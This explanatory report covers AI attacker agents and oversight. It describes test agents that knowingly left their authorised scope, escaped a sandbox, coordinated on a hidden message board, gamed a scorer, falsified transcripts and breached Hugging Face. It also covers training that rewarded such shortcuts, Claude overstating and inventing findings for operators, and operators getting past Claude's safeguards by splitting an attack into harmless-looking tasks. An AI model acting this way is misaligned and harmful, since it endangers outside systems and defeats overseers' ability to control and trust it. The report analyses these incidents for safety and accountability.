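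OpenAI later dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 after its own tests raised concerns. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on telling users accurately what work it had done. The second failing makes it harder to reconstruct what an agent did, because an operator who relies on the agent's own summary may never learn of a step outside the scope. A separate log of the agent's commands would avoid this, provided the agent cannot alter it.

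### What reinforcement learning contributes

When an agent attacks an outsider, reinforcement learning is only one of at least four things that could have contributed. Pre-training gave the agent knowledge of the technique. Reinforcement learning may have made it more persistent or more likely to use shortcuts, since training that rewards a captured flag could plausibly teach a model to get flags by any available means. The instructions may also have been vague, and the test may have contained a fault or an unusual opportunity for such an attack.

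AISI's comparison of cheating rates is some evidence that training affects cheating. More capable models did not cheat more often, which makes it less likely that cheating simply comes with greater ability. AISI concludes that the specifics of training, including training meant to make a model behave well, substantially affect cheating. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models come from two companies and differ in their pre-training data and in many other ways.

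OpenAI's explanation of GPT-6 Astra's improvement has the same problem. The system card attributes the improvement to changes ranging from the make-up of the pre-training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. If a company changes both between models, outsiders cannot work out how much each contributed, even if they trust the measured improvement.

Instructions and test design clearly have some influence on an agent's behaviour. According to Anthropic's assessment of four incidents during its own evaluations, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. An agent with those instructions could mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise. The same trained model might have behaved differently if the instructions had been true, though this doesn't excuse every later step,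 particularly if the agent finds evidence that the server is real.

*Pentest-R1* comes closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because its researchers changed the training while keeping the starting model and the test tasks the same. They measured success but did not count out-of-scope actions, so their results support claims about the agent's ability but not about whether it stayed in scope.

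A similar experiment could measure conduct. Researchers would save copies of a model before and after reinforcement learning, then run both with identical instructions on a practice network that offers a tempting shortcut through an outsider's machine. A third copy could be trained the same way but with a penalty for leaving the scope. If the model left the scope more often after training than before, and less often when trained with the penalty than without it, the reward would be a likely cause. A thousand runs of each copy would usually be enough to tell a rate of 5% from one of 8%.

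Differences in ability would complicate the comparison, because a model may attempt a supply-chain attack without being able to complete it. The researchers would therefore have to count attempts as well as completed attacks. In AISI's simulation, too, part of the gap between 6.3% and 29.2% could reflect GPT-6 Astra's greater skill.

### Authorising an agent by its measured rate

Someone deciding whether to authorise an operation can list the machines, accounts and people that a language-model agent is allowed to affect, even though they cannot list everything it might do. If affecting anything else is treated as a violation, evaluators can count the runs in which the agent broke the rule, including through actions that nobody had imagined before the test.

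The resulting rate can help an authoriser make a decision, particularly about repeated use. If an agent attacks an outsider in 6.3% of operations, the chance of at least one such attack in ten independent operations is about 48%. At 29.2%, it is about 97%. At that higher rate, an authoriser should expect an attack on an outsider within ten operations, even though the rate does not identify who would be attacked or how.

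GPT-5.5 had no violations, but this is limited reassurance because it had a smaller set of tests than the other two models. An agent with no violations in 50 runs could still have a true rate of nearly 6%, close to the 6.3% measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a violation, as it does for an attacker agent. On Zero Energy, at $168 and 15 hours a run, that would cost around $500,000 and take around five years of computing time, although many runs could take place at once. Cheaper simulations allow more runs but resemble the real operation less.

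The rate also helps evaluators decide how strong the outer barriers must be. Suppose a separate control on network traffic stops 99 of every 100 attempts to leave the scope. A rate of 29.2% then falls to about 0.3%, or about three successful violations in 1,000 operations, assuming the agent does not learn to bypass the control. AISI warns that such barriers may become less reliable as models get better at escaping them, so evaluators should test the agent and the barrier together.

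A single percentage combines violations of very different severity. Scanning one extra machine is much less serious than planting malicious code in a program that thousands of people use. Evaluators can report a separate rate for each broad type of violation, such as inspecting systems, breaking in, altering data and deceiving people. Violations that no one predicted will usually still fall under one of these types. The authoriser can then accept a low rate of stray scans but refuse any measurable rate of sabotage.

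The test conditions also have to match the operation, because a rate measured with clear instructions and working safeguards is weak evidence about the same model with neither. AISI switched safeguards off, so its 29.2% is a poor estimate for the public version of GPT-6 Astra. It may be a better guide to what hostile operators would get from a model they run themselves, since they can leave out separate filters. Haigh expects models with publicly available weights to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027, according to Help Net Security. The people who launch those models may have no measured rate unless they run their own tests.

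## Incidents in which agents reached real systems

In July 2026, language-model agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. Hugging Face published a disclosure, and OpenAI published a technical report. Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined the agents' records. These accounts document the agents' attack on a real outside company in unusual detail.

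### The assigned task

Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. The agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a flag. Its instructions allowed only one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. It worked in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access, but could install software from a package service inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

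By 8 July some agents had left the test environment and reached the internet through flaws in the package service. They had also begun leaving each other messages through the service, although OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board by 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

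Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified vulnerability is useless for attacking 30–40% of the targets. OpenAI found that 198 of the tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that worked longer on a task were also more likely to join the board.

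### How the attack spread

On 10 July an agent found and shared 14 working sets of login details that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, agents got Hugging Face's servers to return internal data, and that afternoon they ran their first commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one part of the system to having administrator-level access in several others. In all, according to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories.

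About 700 agents took part. Roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The participants were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But the agents did not choose independently, so a rate measured on single agents is a poor guide to what a large group will do. Once one agent had shown that it could read data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds dropped other work to join. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% joined.

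The agents also gave each other assignments. One agent took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task, then sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent. A supervisor could have read every instruction written by a person without seeing any of these assignments.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. They could produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything, and METR believes they could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to check the record of each attempt and reject any flag obtained improperly. The agents spent several days looking for ways to get past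 this check, which OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not have.

METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, and that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), had instead described the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test solutions. OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

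METR's evidence favours METR's reading but does not rule out the other. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found that 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, so at least 86 expressed both. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

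Hugging Face could not easily have determined from its own logs whether an agent was looking for solutions or for the scorer, because either search would involve many of the same private files. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence, although in some cases it contains no definite plan, only a hope of finding something that might be useful to the other agents.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their authorised scope, so they did not attack it out of ignorance. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher from a hijacked system. METR searched all the transcripts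 and found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none tried to.

### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI had already seen some of the behaviour that led to an attack on Hugging Face, though it did not foresee the attack. In May, agents in training were stuck on tasks that needed files they could not reach. One left a note on the package service asking other agents for a file, and others began leaving notes too. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

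On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents reached an outside website.

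Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some could have prompted an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

The incident was therefore only partly unforeseeable. Nobody could have predicted the route into Hugging Face, because the agents discovered its weaknesses as they went. But after 27 June, OpenAI's staff had enough information to predict that agents would keep leaving their sandboxes. They could have stopped the evaluation without knowing where the agents would go next.

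### Detection and notification

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring flagged the compromise by connecting several suspicious signals. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, when it still did not know which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

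OpenAI learned of its part in the attack because agents went on to attack OpenAI as well. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later, and in the meantime agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

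This was nine days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face. The company knew about the intrusion before it heard from OpenAI, but until then it did not know whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. It claims the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but it rests on applying the system to an incident OpenAI already understood. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor identifying a problem. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on the board 26 minutes after first extracting internal data, so even an alert that met this target could have come too late to stop them from sharing the credentials.

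### Escape, misconfiguration and open access

The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped by getting past a barrier OpenAI had put in their way. The Claude models that breached three outside organisations during Anthropic's evaluations were already connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration.

Developers also sometimes give agents internet access deliberately. In one of OpenAI's training runs in May, an agent with this access could not find a file and used a stranger's exposed login token to look for it on Hugging Face.

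Stronger isolation could have prevented the escape, and checking the connection before launch could have prevented the misconfiguration. Neither measure helps when the agent is supposed to be online, so developers then have to rely on the agent's conduct and on limits on what it can do on the sites it visits.

The agents' beliefs also explain their actions better in some of these cases than in others. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but no such mistaken belief excuses the agents that had written down that Hugging Face was out of scope.

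AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). If the runs were independent, the true rate could be from about 4.5% to 14%. OpenAI later said incidents involving AISI and Irregular, a security company, were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

The longest notification delay involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent accessed the portal on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of the access 84 days later, on 10 September. Besides the security risk, a delay this long can make the incident harder to reconstruct, because an organisation that does not know about an intrusion has no reason to preserve the relevant logs.

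The table compares these cases, with delays counted from the first known access. Dashes mark missing information, and the table leaves out cases involving Meta and Google.

| Case | Was the step anticipated? | Who noticed it | Time until the operator knew | Time until the victim was told | What the records allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service, from 26 June | No, but agents had misused the service since May | OpenAI's monitoring tool, then its responders | 1 day to the first alert, 9 days to discovery of the takeover | OpenAI was the victim | A dated sequence of the main steps |
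| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Neither the target nor the route | Hugging Face | 9 days | 9 days, after the victim had found the intrusion itself | Most of the steps and much of the agents' reasoning |
| Anthropic's three breached organisations | No, the instructions described an offline simulation | – | – | – | – |
| AISI's test runs | – | – | – | – | A count of 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | – | – | – | 84 days | – |

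Most of this evidence comes from tests with reduced safeguards, and much of it from the organisations whose agents were involved. Incidents that nobody noticed are missing, so the known delays probably understate how long an intrusion can go unrecognised.

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the safeguards it uses for its public products (software and instructions) reduced agents' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Among tens of thousands of agents, a few could still misbehave, and the message board in July started with one agent.

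None of these cases was a military operation. A military operator would choose the target deliberately, so the attack itself would not be unexpected, although the agent might still reach systems outside the authorised scope. The operator would also have strong reasons to keep its records secret and not to notify the victim.

### Reviewing millions of log entries

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines. Hugging Face says this analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The company used the results to reconstruct the timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity.

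The records inside OpenAI were far larger. METR and Redwood received 1.2 million entries from the message board, fragments that they joined into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. At 30 seconds each, the messages alone would take one person about 525 hours, or 13 working weeks, to read.

The investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many contained several million tokens (words or parts of words). Even if each had contained only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

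They therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

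The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch them lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed.

Checking a random sample by hand works well for estimating how common something is. METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Sampling is much less useful for finding a rare but important event. If one message in 1,000 contained the decisive instruction, there would be around 60 such messages on the board, but a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90% of the time.

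### Records that agents could alter

Many of the agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. Some developed a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not human investigators. But an investigator who relied on those entries would still be wrong about what had happened.

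OpenAI, however, states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to verify it, so neither document explains the discrepancy.

The record has other gaps. Part of an agent's transcript could disappear when its environment restarted. METR estimates that it had slightly more than 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. It saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but could not rule out that some attempts succeeded. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator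 access to the service that stored it.

The investigators also could not establish why many agents, including all 11 that seemed most important in coordinating the attack, stopped within a short period early on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs. If so, the attack may have wound down partly by accident, and no one can tell from the records how far it would otherwise have gone.

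An investigator can normally learn more about a model by rerunning it under changed conditions. METR could not do this with the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had taken it out of use and restricted access to it. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented outsiders from testing, for example, whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if their tasks had been solvable.

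OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood concentrates on a single week. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the analysis, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions.

### The part played by training

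OpenAI's investigation found cases in which reinforcement learning had rewarded the kind of behaviour that later led to the attack. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools couldn't set the time. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

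OpenAI reviewed its models' reasoning from training and found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI suspects that this began with legitimate training in teamwork, which the agents then applied where nobody had asked them to cooperate.

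This is more direct evidence about reinforcement learning than a comparison between finished models, because it tracks behaviour during training and identifies particular rewards that encouraged it. It does not show how much those rewards contributed to the attack. OpenAI did not report training a second copy of the model without the faulty rewards, and the impossible tasks and messages from other agents also played a part. OpenAI's own staff did the analysis, and the origins of the behaviour in training were outside METR's remit.

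METR wants independent investigators to examine the origins of an agent's behaviour after serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

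## Evidence of use by states and criminals

In 2020 Buchanan and colleagues predicted that attackers would adopt machine learning only where it was simpler, cheaper or more effective than their existing tools. They thought this would limit its use for some time. NotPetya had spread through thousands of networks with a common password-stealing tool and a known vulnerability, so a state that wanted similar destruction did not need a more sophisticated method. Attackers also lacked training data. They had to break into a network to collect it, and by then often had enough access that machine learning would add little.

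Buchanan and colleagues expected the earliest gains in deceptive emails and perhaps in finding software flaws. They expected reinforcement learning to take longer, but pointed out that experts had underestimated it before. Some had thought a computer was a decade away from beating the best Go players, but one did so less than two years later. They therefore thought it unwise to rule out attackers having a usable system within a few years.

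Later cases have supported their rule about adoption. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. In May 2026 Google reported the first attacker it had found using an exploit that it believed AI had developed for a previously unknown flaw. But both cases relied on large language models rather than small attacker agents. A language model avoids the shortage of data because its pre-training already covers networks and software. The company that makes the model does any reinforcement learning, and attackers can buy or steal access to it.

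### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used the company's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

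Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen login details to go further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

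The operators were therefore approving stages of the attack, not individual steps, and they relied on Claude's account of its work. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. An operator with ten minutes to read a summary could easily approve the next stage based on false information. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because someone has to check every result.

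The 80–90% figure is a rough estimate. Anthropic could see the requests that reached Claude but not the operators at work, so it inferred the division of labour from the pace, volume and pattern of activity. At its peak the system carried out several operations a second, which is good evidence of automation because a person couldn't direct that many one at a time. But the group had also written software that tracked the attack and managed the transitions between phases, and ordinary software can work at that speed too. The figure doesn't separate the steps that Claude chose from those that the surrounding software determined.

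Outsiders could check very little of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that the report contained no *indicators of compromise*, hard evidence that other defenders can use to look for signs of the same attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also criticises the lack of indicators. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Anthropic claimed "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored, but its report does not set out the evidence.

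Beaumont's point about familiar techniques is compatible with Anthropic's account. Anthropic accepts that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and says the novelty was in how Claude coordinated them. The lack of indicators weakens the account more, because it leaves Anthropic, which sells Claude, as the only source for the attribution, the number of victims and Claude's share of the work.

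### Better-documented cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026 and publishes indicators for several of them. The best corroborated is a Russian espionage campaign, GTG-20006. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the operators to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard, and in July Microsoft had separately described one of their methods, which used hotel wi-fi. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Their AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until none did.

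This cycle resembles reinforcement learning because it uses the result of each attempt to improve the next. However, the agents changed the malware, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone changed the model's weights. People still made each targeting decision in the intrusions, although some scheduled jobs automatically renewed stolen access and copied victims' files.

Criminals have delegated more of the work to AI agents. In one case, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. According to Anthropic, such operators often set a general goal and let the model work out the rest, and they may not understand the network they are stealing from. They cannot anticipate the agent's steps, but this matters little to them because they have no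 authorised scope to stay within.

Anthropic warns against equating autonomy with harm. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

In September, Google's analysts had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By November, they had found attackers automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws without human involvement, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The evidence came from a server the attackers had left exposed, which held a framework called exploit_agent. The framework compared web software before and after a security update, identified what the update had fixed,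 then wrote an exploit and ran it. A configuration file contained comments in Russian, and the victims suggested an interest in French websites. A person had built the framework, so the claim of autonomy covers discovery and exploitation, not the whole operation.

The most serious allegation against a state concerns ARTEX, a freely available attack framework that uses a large language model. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes a 13 November FBI alert warning that a variety of attackers had used it since at least August. Three weeks later, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using it to breach several US agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. The newspaper cited US officials, and Beijing denies allegations of this kind, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies,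 NYT reports* (2026). Because anyone can download ARTEX, its presence on a network is weak evidence of who used it.

### Research, procurement and fielding

The clearest public link between a state and reinforcement learning for attack is a Swiss master's thesis, *Adaptive Strategy Learning for Offensive Cyber Agents*. Landolt (2025) used proximal policy optimisation to train agents in a simulator to scan machines, break into them and gain higher privileges. The project partner was the Cyber-Defence Campus of armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, and one of the examiners worked there. Landolt compared several network designs. One chose from a wide range of actions, while the others relied heavily on a few and earned little reward in the test. The limitations Landolt lists include the gap between simulation and real networks and poor support for opposing agents. Landolt presents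 the work as a contribution to defence. The partnership is evidence of official interest in the technique, but not that Switzerland has a weapon based on it.

American programmes are much larger, but their public descriptions rarely explain how the agents are trained. US Cyber Command assigned $5 million of its 2026 budget to its Artificial Intelligence for Cyberspace Operations project, according to SC Media's *US Cyber Command launches AI cyber ops project*. This is about 0.4% of its $1.3 billion research and development budget, and the project mainly prepares data and runs 90-day pilots. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, earlier ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition that Landolt cites as a demonstration of autonomous defence.

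Cyber Command also wants to use commercial models. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes a task force set up with the National Security Agency to assess how to run them safely on highly classified systems. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the command's chief AI officer, told Axios that the command was building infrastructure that could switch between models from any vendor or country (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). Switching models makes unforeseen steps harder to anticipate, because testing one model provides little evidence of the steps its replacement will take.

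The startup Twenty has a US Cyber Command contract worth up to $12.6 million and a $240,000 research contract with the Navy, according to Red Hot Cyber. Its chief executive told Axios that it was founded to "industrialize cyber warfare" (*Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion*, 2026). The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn* reports that the company declined to give details of its military and intelligence work. The contracts show that the US military is paying for automated attack tools, but not that it has used one or that any of the tools was trained with reinforcement learning.

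The most ambitious known project is ECHOTRIBBLE, which the US Army opened to bidders in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), its agents would find targets on an enemy network, copy themselves to other devices, and disable or delete the targets, all with minimal human oversight. Operators could set triggers in advance to determine what and where the agents attack. The agents would report back as little as possible, then erase themselves. By contrast, a US military request for defensive agents, called IRON, requires a "complete and automated audit trail" for every action, according to DefenseScoop, a trade publication.

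An agent designed to hide its traces from the enemy may also leave few for its own side to examine. Hyrum Anderson, the head of an AI security company, raised the problem of unforeseen steps in an interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. He thought such an agent might well hit its target, but asked whether it would disable an American water utility on the way. ECHOTRIBBLE was still an early prototype in October, and there is no public evidence of a working version.

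Army Cyber Command already uses other agents. Its Task Force Lexington trains them in a closed environment and then lets them operate under supervision on the Army's own network, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. In October Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, listed attacking networks among the missions for which it uses such agents. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that he also said all their work still had a human in the loop. A board decides which tasks an agent may later do alone, according to Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026). Eubank officially stated that the Army has agents in service, but he did not describe any attack they had carried out.

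Evidence about Chinese development comes mainly from companies that caught people using their models. Google found a China-linked espionage group using its Gemini model to design a framework that would observe a target, reason about it and act. The group was still trying to build the framework when Google disabled its accounts and other assets, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, whose agents found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month. Anthropic calls this espionage but does not show that a government directed it. In Britain, the tests by AISI and the NCSC measure what commercial models can do and are not evidence of a British attack programme.

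| Case | Type of system | Stage that public evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss thesis | Attacker agents trained with reinforcement learning | Research in a simulator |
| Twenty's contracts | AI-enabled attack tools, training method undisclosed | Procurement |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Autonomous agents, training method undisclosed | Procurement and early prototypes |
| Task Force Lexington | AI agents, training method undisclosed | In service on the Army's own network, under supervision |
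| GTG-1002 | Language-model agents | Use, attributed to China by one company |
| GTG-20006 | Language-model agents | Use, attributed to Russia with some outside corroboration |
| ARTEX against US agencies | Language-model agents | Suspected use, attributed to China by US officials |

There appears to be no public confirmation that any state has run an operation with an attacker agent trained by reinforcement learning. The state-linked operations in the table used language models that developers probably trained with reinforcement learning, but no public account traces a particular step in these operations to that training.

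### How much the silence proves

A state that had used such an agent would have good reasons to hide it. Disclosure would help the victim find the intrusion and help other countries defend against the tool. The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that no state has used one. An analyst might think there is a 20% chance that some state has used an attacker agent, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard about it if so. Hearing nothing should then lower the 20% estimate only to about 18%. If the chance of hearing about it were 90%, hearing nothing would lower the estimate to about 2%.

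The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. GTG-1002 became public because its operators ran the attack through the service of an American company that was monitoring its use. An attacker agent can run without such a service. The small policy network described earlier would fit in a file of roughly 70 kilobytes and run on any laptop. The public record also varies between countries. The United States publishes budgets and requests for bids, so a count of known programmes partly measures how open each government is.

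A better reason to doubt that states rely on attacker agents is that the published ones are not very good. Simon and colleagues' agents failed on most simulated networks of 40 machines. Secret research may be further ahead. But a state that wants an automated intruder can now adapt a language model that already writes its own exploits, so it has little reason to choose the older approach by the standard that Buchanan and colleagues set in 2020. Small policies may still appeal for narrow jobs on machines with no outside connection, where a large model would be too big to install. Routine use therefore seems unlikely, but a limited trial could easily have gone unnoticed.

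### Why forensic traces rarely reveal training

A script, a person and a learned policy can all leave the same connections, commands and altered files for investigators to find on a victim's network. The agent that tried one exploit after another in the experiment by Simon and colleagues would have looked like a crude script. If its developers had copied the policy into a decision tree and used the tree for the attack, analysts who recovered the program would have found readable rules and might have assumed that a person wrote them.

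The malware behind Emotet, a vast network of infected computers, avoids *honeypots*, decoy machines that defenders set up to study attackers. Buchanan and colleagues report that some analysts suspected it used machine learning to do this, but could only speculate. It may not need machine learning, because honeypots are often virtual machines and a programmer can write an ordinary rule that checks for those.

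Speed and adaptation are equally ambiguous evidence of learning. A high rate of activity shows that software is at work, but the software need not have learned anything. Malware that keeps changing until security products fail to detect it might come from agents like those of GTG-20006, but researchers achieved something similar in 2016 with a *genetic algorithm*, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that work.

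The firmest identifications relied on evidence from the attackers' side. Anthropic had the requests that operators sent to Claude, and Google had the exposed server, where the access keys for the language models had a label referring to automatic exploitation. Defenders can sometimes recognise a framework from the attacks they receive. Google's analysts say that current frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed and leave distinctive traces in traffic and code, according to Help Net Security. But exploit_agent was connected to several models, so even correctly identifying it would not reveal which model chose a given step, let alone how the model's developers had trained it.

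The victim of an attacker agent may never receive its policy, because the agent can run on the attackers' own computer and send only its chosen actions across the network. If investigators did recover the weights, they could run the policy and study its behaviour, but training by imitation can produce a file of the same form. To establish that the policy came from reinforcement learning, they would normally need the training code, the reward, the logs or the testimony of someone involved. A value function stored with the policy would strongly suggest reinforcement learning, but a policy trained with proximal policy optimisation does not need its value function to act, so the developers can delete that function before the operation.

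## Responsibility under international law

Two countries are at war. A military unit in one of them launches an agent to destroy a lawful target, a computer that runs the enemy's air defences. The agent breaks into a hospital's server in a neutral country and attacks the computer from there, a step nobody foresaw. The server may keep working and the hospital's staff may notice nothing, or the break-in may crash it and a patient may die because surgeons cannot see the records they need.

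The case is hypothetical, but in July 2026 agents similarly entered the systems of an outsider, Hugging Face, while pursuing something else. Whether the unit, its commander or its country is responsible depends partly on what they should have foreseen, although under some rules foresight makes no difference. Most of the relevant rules require them to foresee the kinds of step an agent may take, but none requires them to foresee that this particular hospital would be involved.

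### Armed conflict and "attack"

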